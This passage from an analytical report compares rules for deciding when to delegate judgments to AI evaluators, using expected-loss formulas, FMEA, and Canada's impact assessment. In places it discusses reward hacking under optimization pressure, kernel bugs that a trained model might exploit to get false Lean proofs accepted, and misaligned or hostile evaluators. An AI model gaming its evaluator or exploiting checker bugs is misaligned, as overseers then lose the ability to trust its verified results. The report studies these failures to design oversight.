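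The 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 on storing long-term memories, which should make the geometric mean 0, but Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using a constant a thousand times as large would have about doubled the result, because the tenth root of 1,000 is about 2. If an organisation replaces zeros in the same way, its decisions in the hardest cases will depend on an arbitrary number.

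Comparing the lowest score with a threshold is the same as a veto rule with one floor for all criteria. Fourati finds the pure minimum too sparse to be practical, since it changes only when the weakest ability improves. This is a good objection to using the minimum to track progress, but a weaker one to using it for delegation, where the weakest criterion may be what should determine the decision.

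### What engineers learned from multiplying risk ratings

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the longest-tested example of multiplying scores. Engineers use it to list the ways a product or process could fail and to decide which to fix first. According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, a United States military standard first described FMEA in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

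A team rates each possible failure from 1 to 10 on severity, occurrence (how often its cause arises) and detection. High ratings are bad on all three, so a detection rating of 10 means that the existing checks are very unlikely to catch the problem. Severity therefore corresponds to stakes and detection to verifiability, with both scales reversed. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

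risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Multiplying the ratings gives 40 for a failure rated 10, 2 and 2, and 64 for one rated 4, 4 and 4. A team that handles the highest scores first would deal with the moderate failure before the one that could kill someone.

A product punishes extreme weakness only when low scores are bad. A low risk rating is good, but it also lowers the product, so it can offset a terrible rating. Converting the ratings to favourable scores between 0 and 1 reverses the order. The ratings 10, 2 and 2 become 0, 0.89 and 0.89, with a product of 0, while 4, 4 and 4 become three scores of 0.67, with a product of 0.30. An organisation that multiplies ratings must therefore check whether high ratings are good or bad.

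In 2019, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG) and the German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with tables of "action priority" (AIAG, 2019). *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a presentation by AIAG's director of quality products and services (Gray, 2019), gives two reasons for the change: the product weights all three factors equally, and different combinations of them can give the same product.

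Barsalou illustrates both problems with two failures, rated 10, 6, 2 and 2, 6, 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Both sets of ratings multiply to 120. The first failure threatens life, but existing checks are excellent at catching it. Customers would hardly notice the second. The new table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, so it rates the first High and the second Low. If a failure is rated High, the team must improve the design or process, or document a strong reason for leaving it alone.

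Putting severity first does not make the table a veto or a lexical ordering. In Barsalou's compact version, the ratings 10, 2, 2 are Low, and so are 4, 4, 4. Even a failure with a severity of 10 that nobody could detect is Low if its occurrence rating is 1. The table does, however, reverse the product's ranking of some other pairs. The ratings 10, 4, 2 multiply to only 80 but are High, while 5, 5, 6 multiply to 150 and are Low.

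Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of ratings to see how often the two methods disagree. Requiring action at a risk priority number of 100 or more would have excluded 249 of the 3,199 combinations rated High in the table and included 625 of the 4,725 rated Low. Real failures are not spread randomly over the scales, and the simulation can't show which method prevents more accidents. Barsalou chose the cutoff of 100 only for the comparison and advises against using any cutoff in practice.

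Well before 2019, engineers supplemented the risk priority number with something like a veto. Quality Digest (2020) points out that the earlier practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number. The long use of FMEA in industry is therefore poor evidence that multiplying scores is safe without a veto.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

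Canada's federal government uses an additive score to decide how strictly to control automated decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, meaning the measures that reduce the risk. In the version dated May 2026, the answers about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points:

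| Risk area | Maximum points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 13% |
| System | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9% |
| Decision | 8 | 5% |
| Impact | 52 | 31% |
| Data | 55 | 33% |

The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies, with boundaries at 25, 50 and 75 per cent. Higher levels have stricter requirements, including more human involvement in the decisions.

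The rule is compensatory because a low score in one area offsets a high score in another. The questions about impact cover rights, health, economic interests and reversibility. A system with the worst possible answer to every one of them would get 52 points. If it scored nothing elsewhere, its total would be 31 per cent, which is Level II, or "moderate impact". Real systems are unlikely to have this profile, since a system that does serious harm will usually score points in other areas too, but the example shows that the worst impact score is not enough on its own to put a system above Level II. Questions about data can also add more points than questions about impact.

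A department may deduct 15 per cent from a system's raw score if it earns at least 80 per cent of the 77 mitigation points, and nothing otherwise. A system with a raw score of 95, or 56 per cent, is at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score falls to 80.75, or 48 per cent, which is Level II. The deduction cannot lower a system by more than one level, and a system with a raw score above about 88 per cent stays at Level IV however good its safeguards are. The formula therefore limits how much safeguards can lower the score, which an ordinary weighted sum of risks and safeguards would not do.

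Safeguards often leave a system's score unchanged. In one of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a system used in processing claims had a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. It stayed at 30 points and Level I. Its mitigation score would have been too low to earn a deduction under either the current maximum mitigation score of 77 or the maximum of 46 in an older version of the tool.

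The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the option with the lowest score when they do not know the answer to a question. If the question is about risk, this scores an unknown risk as a low one. An organisation scoring AI evaluators should instead give any unmeasured criterion the least favourable score.

World Privacy Forum (2024) warns that scores from such tools can create new risks when people make errors or misread them, especially if documentation and guidance are lacking. A total of 48 per cent depends on how someone allotted points to 65 questions, so it may be less precise than it looks. Departments that use the tool must publish their final results, so outsiders can at least see where the points came from.

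### Why an organisation might still prefer a score

A weighted score uses information that a veto rule discards. An equally weighted sum gives 0.87 to a judgment that scores 1 on three criteria and 0.49 on the fourth, but only 0.50 to one that scores 0.5 on all four. Floors of 0.5 would reject the first and accept the second. A weighted score also lets an organisation rank the judgments it might delegate and start with the best.

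Scores also make trade-offs visible. Anyone who reads the weights can work out how much more auditability the organisation would require to accept higher stakes, and can object. Critics of the Canadian tool can argue that 55 points for data and 52 for impact is the wrong proportion. The trade-offs behind a veto rule's floors are much harder to see. An analyst can also vary the weights within a reasonable range and see which decisions change. If a judgment passes under every plausible set of weights, there is little point in arguing about the exact numbers.

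The most practical advantage of a score is that it is less sensitive than a veto rule to noise in individual ratings. Suppose a judgment deserves 0.6 on all four criteria, and each rating contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A veto rule with floors of 0.5 would reject it about half the time. An equally weighted sum with a threshold of 0.5 would reject it only about 2 per cent of the time, because errors in different directions partly cancel.

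This advantage depends on the errors being independent. If the same flawed test inflates both verifiability and optimization pressure, adding the two ratings does not cancel the error. A weighted sum also dampens real warnings along with noise. If training cuts a judge's verifiability from 0.9 to 0.5, an equally weighted total falls by only 0.1, and a judgment that had passed by more than 0.1 will still pass.

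## Deriving the rule from expected loss

Floors and weights both require an organisation to decide how much verifiability is enough for given stakes, but it can instead work this out from costs. Delegating a judgment saves the cost of a person but sometimes lets through a wrong verdict that nobody catches. Delegation is worthwhile if the saving is larger than the average loss per delegated judgment.

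### The break-even loss

Assume for now that a person would always reach the right verdict. Let e be the probability that the AI evaluator is wrong, m the probability that a wrong verdict goes undetected until it takes effect, L the loss it then causes, and s the saving per verdict from not using a person:

delegate if and only if e × m × L < s

The organisation can therefore accept a loss of at most s / (e × m) per undetected error. Suppose delegating saves $5 per verdict, the evaluator is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and later checks miss 10 per cent of its errors. Then 0.2 per cent of verdicts are undetected errors, and the limit is $5 / 0.002 = $2,500 per undetected error.

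Now suppose a team trains a model against the evaluator, which raises the error rate to 40 per cent and the share of errors missed to 50 per cent. One verdict in five is now an undetected error, so the limit falls by a factor of a hundred, to $25. Optimization pressure can raise both e and m, so it can lower the limit even though the formula has no separate term for it.

The error rate also depends on the material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that when a judge called JEV was at least 90 per cent confident, it was wrong 2.1 per cent of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for AI judges, and 6.5 per cent of the time on another, JudgeBench. If later checks missed 10 per cent of these errors, a $5 saving would justify risking a loss of up to about $2,400 on material like RewardBench's, but only about $770 on material like JudgeBench's.

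The saving is usually the easiest figure to get. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which studies when an AI content moderator should pass a case to a person, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. Six minutes at $50 an hour comes to $5.

Checks and corrections also cost money. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes both in a model of a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI, or delegate it and check the result. Suppose an automatic check costs $0.50 per verdict and a person decides every case it flags as an error, at $5 each. If there are no false alarms, $4.41 of the original saving remains and the limit falls from $2,500 to $2,205. Under training pressure, the limit falls from $25 to $17.50.

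In Huang and colleagues' model, a tiny change in the worker's ability to check can change which arrangement is best. The simple formula behaves the same way. The organisation should delegate every such verdict if an error costs $2,490 and none if it costs $2,510. This cutoff is less troubling than a floor because the two options cost almost the same near the break-even point. Delegating at $2,510 wastes only 2 cents per verdict.

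Huang and colleagues also show that a worker who bears less of the loss than the institution may rationally check too little. If a team keeps the whole $5 saving but pays only a tenth of any loss, delegation will look worthwhile to the team as long as an error would cost less than $25,000.

### When people make mistakes too

Let h be the probability that a person deciding the case would reach a wrong verdict that takes effect. Delegation then adds only the difference between the two risks:

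delegate if and only if (e × m − h) × L < s

If people let through errors in 0.1 per cent of cases, the limit in the first example doubles to $5,000. If they let through errors in 0.2 per cent, there is no limit, because the evaluator is just as safe and costs less. Under training pressure, a human error rate of 0.1 per cent raises the limit only from $25 to $25.13.

A similar condition applies to human review of the AI's output. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives it for systems that read invoices and bank statements. If q is the probability that the output is correct, r the probability of an error remaining after review, and c the cost of review, then:

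review is worthwhile if and only if q < 1 − r − c/L

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $250, perfect reviewers are worth using whenever the AI is less than 98 per cent likely to be right. If reviewers leave errors in 3 per cent of cases, the threshold drops to 95 per cent. Lonkar's paper is purely theoretical, so an organisation has to measure its own reviewers' error rate, r.

Using an average loss also assumes that the evaluator is no more likely to err where errors cost more. Suppose an error would cost $100 in 990 of 1,000 cases and $100,000 in the other 10, and the evaluator makes two undetected errors. If the errors fall at random, the expected loss is about $2.20 per case, so a saving of $5 per case justifies delegation. If both fall among the ten expensive cases, as they might with a misaligned evaluator, the loss is $200 per case. The organisation should therefore measure the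 error rate separately for its most expensive cases.

### Why the criteria multiply

A loss occurs only if the verdict is wrong, the checks miss the error and the error does harm, so the value of improving one factor depends on the others. With a 2 per cent error rate, cutting the miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent saves an average of 10 cents per verdict if a missed error costs $100, and $100 per verdict if it costs $100,000. A weighted sum would give this improvement the same number of points in both cases.

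The formula also gives the extra verifiability needed to offset higher stakes. If the loss becomes ten times as large, the miss rate has to fall to a tenth of its former value. The table shows the verifiability score (one minus the miss rate) at which a $5 saving breaks even.

| Loss per error | Verifiability needed at a 2% error rate | Verifiability needed at a 40% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.5 | 0.975 |
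| $2,500 | 0.9 | 0.995 |
| $25,000 | 0.99 | 0.9995 |
| $250,000 | 0.999 | 0.99995 |

At a 2 per cent error rate, raising the stakes from $2,500 to $25,000 requires another 0.09 points of verifiability. The next tenfold increase requires only 0.009 more, although that smaller gain may be much harder to achieve. No fixed weight on these scores can reproduce this pattern.

A weighted sum could do so if the organisation changed the scale, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

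log L < log s − log e − log m

On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold cut in the miss rate adds as many points to the score as a tenfold cut in the loss. This holds only for the simplest version of the rule, because human errors and the cost of checking add terms, and the logarithm of a sum can't be split into a separate logarithm for each term.

In an expected-loss calculation, as in engineers' risk priority numbers, a very low miss rate can offset an enormous loss. But risk priority numbers multiply ratings, and a rating of 8 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 4, whereas a loss of $8,000 is twice a loss of $4,000.

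### Where auditability enters the formula

An audit comes too late to change m, but it can reduce L by shortening the time the error persists:

L = immediate loss + loss per day × days until correction

Suppose an evaluator wrongly approves a help page that gives customers bad advice. The error costs $100 at once and $40 for each day the page stays up. If nobody notices for 90 days, the loss is $3,700, above the $2,500 limit. An audit that finds the error after 30 days reduces the loss to $1,300, so the organisation can delegate, provided the cost of the audit doesn't use up too much of the saving.

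The audit has to find most of the errors to make this difference. If it examines only a tenth of the verdicts and the remaining errors last the full 90 days, the average loss is still $3,460. Auditing a sample can reduce the loss further when many errors share a cause, because auditors who find one can search the log for the others.

None of this helps if the harm is immediate and permanent, as it may be when an evaluator wrongly approves the release of a dangerous model. An audit may still prevent the next mistake, unless the decision is made only once. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) similarly argues that a case's priority for review should depend on whether anyone can still intervene, as well as on the probability of error, the impact and the cost. In its own test, ranking cases this way was almost no better than ranking by risk alone on one measure, but did better on another.

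### When the calculation acts like a veto

Under an expected-loss rule, a low miss rate can make up for high stakes, but an organisation may refuse that trade when the loss would ruin it. Suppose an error that costs $50 million would bankrupt a company, and each verdict has a 1 in 100 million chance of causing one. The expected loss is only $0.50 per verdict. But at a million verdicts a year, the company has about a 1 per cent chance of going bankrupt each year, or nearly 10 per cent over a decade. If the owners accept at most a 0.1 per cent chance a year, they need a veto on delegation whenever the chance per verdict exceeds 1 in a billion, however much money delegation would save.

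*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) makes the more radical argument that small risks of ruin accumulate until irreversible harm is certain, and that no benefit can outweigh ruin because its harm may be infinite. The paper restricts this reasoning to threats of severe global harm, so the argument would cover very few of the judgments that organisations give to AI evaluators.

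Even an infinite loss doesn't automatically rule out delegation, because people can also approve a dangerous model by mistake. As L grows in the formula with human error, the saving becomes negligible, and the choice depends only on whether e × m is greater or less than h. The result is a lexical ordering, in which the judgment should go to whichever decision-maker is less likely to let a disaster through, and cost matters only to break a tie.

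A poorly known miss rate can also block delegation. Lonkar gives the upper limit on an error rate after n independent tests without a single error, at 95 per cent confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a check catches all of 100 planted errors, the upper limit on its miss rate is almost 3 per cent. With a 2 per cent error rate and a $5 saving, delegation is then justified only for judgments with up to about $8,500 at stake. Getting the upper limit below 0.1 per cent takes about 2,995 planted errors without a miss, which raises that amount to $250,000. For a judgment with $10 million at stake, the organisation would need about 120,000 planted errors without a miss. If it can't produce that many realistic and independent errors, it can't justify delegation, even if its check is in fact excellent.

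Using the upper limit is cautious. An organisation that only wanted to minimise expected loss would use its average estimate instead. If it had considered every miss rate equally likely before testing, that estimate would be 1 in 102 after 100 clean tests, and it could accept a loss of up to $25,500 from a miss. But the $10 million judgment would still need about 40,000 clean tests, so the answer would be the same for most organisations.

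Adding more AI judges may not solve the problem, because their errors tend to occur together. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of responses. The judges were 91 to 93 per cent accurate, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges each had an 8 per cent error rate and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.64 per cent of cases, which would permit a loss of up to about $780. At 7.7 times that rate, the limit falls to about $100.

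Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that even unanimity among nine judges from seven model families was weak evidence. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99 per cent of the time. At the measured accuracy, the organisation could act on unanimous verdicts without further checks only if each error cost no more than about $55. At the theoretical accuracy, the limit would be $50,000. The judges were older models, and some of their errors may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Still, if shared errors keep the miss rate too high, another similar judge won't help, and the organisation needs a different kind of check.

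A single flaw can also cause many wrong verdicts at once. A thousand errors at $2,500 each cost $2.5 million whether they happen over a year or in an afternoon, so the expected loss is the same. But a company that could pay this over a year might not survive paying it all at once.

### Weighing the best case against the worst

All these calculations need the probability of a wrong verdict, which may be impossible to estimate if the evaluator might be misaligned. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, avoid the problem by comparing only the best and worst cases. In their model, a designer decides how far to let an AI choose which patients receive a treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and not treating is worth 0. The designer knows how often the treatment works in each group of patients, but not whether the AI is aligned or how well other information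 about the patients predicts success. The designer maximises:

η × worst-case payoff + (1 − η) × best-case payoff

Here η (eta) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the designer cares about the worst case. The designer can limit the risk by fixing the share of each group that the AI treats and restricting the information the AI receives.

Suppose treatment works for 4/9 of the patients in a group, and the designer puts weight η = 5/8 on the worst case. If the AI has unrestricted information and treats 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI picks exactly the right patients and earns 4/9, while a hostile one picks only patients whom the treatment harms and earns −4/9. The weighted total is −1/9, so treating nobody would be better. If the designer instead provides only information that never reveals a patient's chance of success to be below 1/3, and lets the AI treat 1/6 of the group, the best case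 is 1/6 and the worst is −1/18. The weighted total is then 1/36, so relying on the AI is better than treating nobody.

A designer who puts full weight on the worst case never relies on the AI, while one who puts no weight on it relies on the AI for every group without restriction. A designer between these extremes may rely on the AI for only some groups. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, treatment works for 44 per cent of patients aged 18 to 39, 70 per cent of those aged 40 to 75, and 10 per cent of those over 75. As η rises, the designer stops relying on the AI first for the oldest group, then for the middle one and finally for the youngest.

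This order follows how far each success rate is from 50 per cent, where treating everyone and treating no one are equally good. If treatment rarely works, treating no one is already a good policy, and restricting information gives less protection against a hostile AI.

An organisation could apply the model to an AI evaluator by reading "treat" as "approve" and sorting submissions into groups with known rates of acceptable work. It would then rely on the evaluator mainly where past rates give the least guidance on whether to approve. The MIT CISR matrix does nearly the reverse, leaving ambiguous decisions to people. The two differ partly because the designer in the model has no skilled reviewers and, without the AI, can only treat everyone in a group or no one. The model's ordering is therefore most relevant where people can't examine individual cases.

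The model also assumes that the AI is either fully aligned or fully hostile, and that the designer knows each group's success rate exactly and chooses only once. Nobody learns from the results, so auditability has no value in the model. The worst case also pairs a hostile AI with the facts it can exploit most. The weight η is therefore not the probability of misalignment, and two people who agree on all the evidence could reasonably choose different values of η.

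### Delegating some problems but not all

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, use probabilities, including probabilities about the agent's beliefs and values. They first ask when someone should be willing to let an agent decide every possible problem. If the person and the agent share the same values, this requires what the paper calls total trust. This means that whenever the person learns that the agent expects an option to be worth at least some amount, the person comes to expect at least that amount too.

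If a person and an agent may have different values, the person should delegate every problem only if the two are almost perfectly aligned. Suppose the person would prefer option A even after learning what the agent believes and wants, but the agent would choose B. The person then shouldn't delegate a problem that offers only A and B. Delegating every problem therefore requires the agent to agree with every preference the person would have after learning the agent's beliefs and wants.

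Delegating a particular kind of problem requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected loss from the agent's mistakes with that from the person's own, over the problems likely to arise. An agent with different values can still have the lower expected loss if it knows more.

In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, each equally likely. The average is −$12.50, so she leaves it closed and gets nothing. If she lets Bob decide, he first learns one amount that is not in the box. But he cares about the square root of a gain or loss, so losing $400 is only four times as bad for him as losing $25. He therefore sometimes opens a box that Alice would leave closed if she knew what he knows. Across the 12 equally likely combinations of the amount in the box and the amount ruled out, his choices earn her about $23 on average. She would earn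 about $29 if he shared her values, but $23 is still better than leaving the box closed.

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate even if she has to pay Bob $50. This is a mistake financially, because the fee exceeds the $23 he earns her. Their score counts the losses Bob avoids as gains, although Alice could avoid them for free by leaving the box closed. Their general point still holds, since delegation is worthwhile at any fee below $23.

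The framework also covers cases where delegation changes which problems arise. This matters for AI evaluators because people may tailor their submissions once they know that a model decides. The organisation should then compare the AI evaluator's errors on the tailored submissions with human evaluators' errors on the submissions they would otherwise have received.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides hold consistent probabilities and maximise expected utility, which they admit AI systems may not do. Their method for comparing losses also covers only choices between accepting and rejecting a gamble, which fits approvals reasonably well but not written critiques. They add that learning whom to trust by trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise. An evaluator's good record on low-stakes judgments is therefore a poor reason to give it high-stakes ones.

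### The probabilities are guesses

An organisation that has never used an evaluator for a task may have little idea of e or m, and the loss from a rare disaster is even harder to estimate. A limit of $2,500 based on such estimates looks far more precise than it is.

The same guesses are implicit in floors and weights. With a 2 per cent error rate and a $5 saving, a verifiability floor of 0.9 is exactly right only if an error costs $2,500. If an error costs $200, the floor keeps people on work that the AI could do more cheaply even without any check. If it costs $25,000, the floor allows an expected loss of $50 per verdict to save $5.

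AI models also act as if they had made such guesses. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, asked eight models to make predictions, such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, and then to act on each prediction or pass the case to a person. If the person never errs and nobody checks the AI's decision afterwards, the cheapest rule is:

act if and only if the probability of being right > 1 − (cost of a person / cost of an error)

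In the main test, the researchers told the models how reliable a prediction was likely to be, but not the cost of an error or of passing a case to a person. GPT-5-mini switched from passing cases on to acting itself when the likely accuracy reached about 53 per cent, as if an error cost twice as much as using a person. GPT-5-nano switched at 91 per cent, as if an error cost eleven times as much. Both are small models that newer ones have overtaken, but the result shows that an organisation can adopt a cost ratio that nobody chose.

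DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained one model to apply the formula. It chose correctly almost every time when the prompt included the likely accuracy, but only about 84 per cent of the time when it had to supply that figure itself. The organisation therefore has to provide the probabilities, even if a model does the arithmetic.

Rough estimates may be good enough. If the error rate is between 1 and 5 per cent and the miss rate is between 5 and 30 per cent, the highest acceptable cost of a mistake for a $5 saving is between about $330 and $10,000. The organisation can delegate a judgment that would cost $100 to get wrong and keep one that would cost $50,000. It needs better measurements only for judgments within that range.

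However, explicit estimates are easy to manipulate. If a team halves its figures for the error rate, the miss rate and the loss, the expected loss falls to an eighth, and each figure can still look plausible.

Estimates also leave out whatever nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) discusses the argument that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the expected loss from the less familiar option. For most organisations that option is the AI evaluator, because they have seen many more of the ways people go wrong. The calculated limit on losses will then tend to be too high, and more precise estimates of the known risks won't correct it.

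## Five cases judged by each rule

An organisation that can't estimate expected losses can still use a matrix, a veto or a weighted score, but its choice of rule will often determine the answer. The versions compared here work as follows:

- The matrix uses verifiability and stakes, each divided at 0.5. The organisation delegates if both scores are at least 0.5, keeps the judgment with people if both are lower, and uses human review if one is high and the other low.
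- The veto permits delegation only if all four scores are at least 0.3.
- The weighted score gives each criterion a weight of 0.25 and permits delegation at a total of 0.6 or more.

Under the veto and the weighted score, people keep every judgment that fails.

| Case | Matrix | Veto | Weighted score | Main reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Proof checking | Review | Keep | Delegate (0.70) | One severe weakness, stakes, among strengths |
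| 2. Style ranking | Review | Delegate | Delegate (0.65) | Verifiability is below the matrix's cut but exactly on the veto's floor |
| 3. Code reward | Delegate | Keep | Delegate (0.675) | The matrix leaves out optimization pressure, the one severe weakness |
| 4. Complaints | Keep | Delegate | Keep (0.40) | Mediocre scores throughout |
| 5. Safety transcripts | Keep | Keep | Keep (0.30) | No disagreement |

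The matrix and the veto agree only on the safety transcripts and give opposite answers for the code reward and the complaints. Real judgments may produce fewer disagreements, because these invented cases are unusually lopsided. In *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence*, 13 surgical trainees were examined at eight stations. Nine passed on their overall mark, and the same number passed when they also had to pass at least half the stations. The extra requirement was mild, but the result shows that two different rules can give the same pass rate.

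### Proof checking and the choice of specification

The veto rule blocks delegation of proof checking because the task scores only 0.1 on stakes, while the weighted score permits it because the other three scores average 0.9. Even if stakes scored 0, the total would be 0.675, so under equal weights no loss, however large, would prevent delegation.

Suppose delegating saves $500 of an engineer's time per proof, and an undetected error costs $10 million. By the break-even formula, delegation is worthwhile only if the probability of an undetected error is below 1 in 20,000. To show this by testing with 95 per cent confidence would take about 60,000 verdicts without an undetected error. The case for delegation therefore has to rest mainly on what a proof checker guarantees.

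Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a small core program, the kernel, that accepts a theorem only if its proof follows from the definitions and axioms. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that everyday checks rely on authors being honest, and it groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For those, it recommends a tool called comparator. Someone first writes the theorem in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the proof in an isolated environment, rechecks it with Lean's kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the file.

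Even this check can fail. *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026) disclosed a kernel bug that let a malicious program get any theorem accepted, including a false one, even when people used comparator. The independent checker nanoda had a different bug instead, and Ramana Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. The Lean Language Reference also describes another kernel bug where nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean. Someone writing an honest proof is unlikely to hit such a bug by chance, but training a model to get proofs accepted would reward it for finding one. Models can already help find these bugs. Patrick Hulin found an earlier kernel bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Lean 4.32.1* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026).

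Using more checkers reduces this risk. In November 2026, the Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture related to prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had produced the 17-million-line proof with Claude's help. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the two groups used several checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof.

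They also had an unusual advantage, because people had agreed on how to state the theorem before anyone had a proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), reviewers used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement in the library.

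Safety-critical code seldom has a complete specification of how it should behave. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must write the specification first, and designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. Ten AI agents wrote a data-compression program called lean-zip and proved it correct, but the blog post *who watches the watchers* reports two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One existed because a specification was missing, and the other was in the software that runs Lean programs.

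A specification can also differ from what its writer intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three formal versions of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is correct. Another omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false, so a sound checker will never accept a proof of it. The third is trivially true but doesn't establish anything about maximums, and a checker will correctly accept a valid proof of it.

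AI-written specifications may be wrong far more often than the 1-in-20,000 limit allows. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) screened GPT-5.6 Sol's formal versions of 626 maths problems, each with a single correct answer. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to one problem, the formal version is probably wrong. The test flagged 1.8 per cent of the problems, a rate 360 times the limit. The test caught these errors, and maths problems are not safety-critical code. But if an organisation's specifications were wrong as often, later checks would have to find more than 99.7 per cent of the errors to meet the limit.

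Errors may also be most common where they do the most harm. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts found that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, partly because it silently repaired mistakes to make the translation compile. If a similar system translated a faulty design, the checker could approve the repaired version while the faulty original went into use.

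People make such mistakes too. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a reference statement in a published benchmark that covered only the complex numbers, although the original theorem also covered the real numbers. Expert annotators later corrected the statement.

Delegation is therefore right if people have settled the specification and independent checkers confirm the proof. If the AI evaluator also decides whether the specification is adequate, a verifiability score of 1.0 is far too high. Human review, the matrix's answer, is right if the reviewer concentrates on the specification. A $100 review of it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $10 million loss by more than 1 in 100,000. Keeping the whole judgment with people is right only if they miss fewer flaws than the AI evaluator and the proof checker together, which is unlikely when the proof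 is long.

### Style ranking and the code reward

Delegating the style ranking is right as long as the dashboard has little influence. Suppose the evaluator gets 30 per cent of rankings wrong and nobody notices 70 per cent of those errors. If delegation saves $0.50 per ranking, it is worthwhile when an undetected error costs less than about $2.40. Human review is right if errors cost more and reviewers can agree on what good style is. If they can't, review will mostly replace one opinion with another. The organisation needs new scores if managers start using the dashboard to train a model or choose which one to release.

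The matrix and the weighted score both lead to delegating the code reward, the matrix because it omits optimization pressure and the weighted score because three high scores outweigh the 0.1 for optimization pressure. Delegation is right if the verifiability score of 0.9 comes from late in training, the test environment has no leaks, and the team would notice a spoiled run.

A training run with 150 steps and 256 responses per step needs 38,400 verdicts. Human graders would cost $192,000 at $5 per verdict. If a run with the AI evaluator costs $2,000 and exploitation spoils half the runs, each good run costs the team $4,000 on average. The veto is right if the team measured verifiability only before training, or if it plans to use the same reward to train a product, where an unnoticed exploit could reach customers. Even then, the team would probably need a better reward, not human graders.

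### Complaints and safety transcripts

The veto rule delegates the complaints because none of their scores is below 0.3, although none is good. It would even delegate a judgment that scored 0.3 on everything and so had the same total as the safety transcripts.

Suppose the evaluator sends 10 per cent of complaints to the wrong team and nobody notices 60 per cent of these mistakes in time. If delegation saves $2 per complaint, it is worthwhile when an undetected mistake costs less than about $33 on average. A late reply might cost only $10. But if one undetected mistake in a thousand delays a report of a dangerous product and costs $50,000, the average rises to about $60, and the matrix and the weighted score are right. If people first remove the complaints that mention injuries or dangerous products, the veto's answer could be right for the rest.

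All three rules leave the safety transcripts to people. Their agreement adds little confidence, because they all use the same low scores for verifiability and stakes. Leaving the transcripts to people would be wrong if they cleared dangerous models more often than the evaluator did, which is possible when they have to read thousands of dull transcripts. A developer can test this by planting dangerous transcripts in a sample and giving it to both people and the evaluator, provided the evaluator can't tell which ones are planted.

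### Changing the numbers

Each row of this table changes one thing and leaves everything else as it was.

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Stakes get a weight of 0.4 and the other criteria 0.2 each | The weighted score for proof checking falls from 0.70 to 0.58, so people keep it |
| Verifiability of style ranking falls from 0.30 to 0.29 | The veto now blocks it, while the weighted score falls only from 0.65 to 0.6475 |
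| The matrix's cuts move from 0.5 to 0.4 | Complaints go from people straight to delegation |
| The veto's floor falls from 0.3 to 0.1 | The veto delegates all five cases, including safety transcripts |
| A geometric mean replaces the weighted sum, with the same threshold of 0.6 | People keep all five cases |

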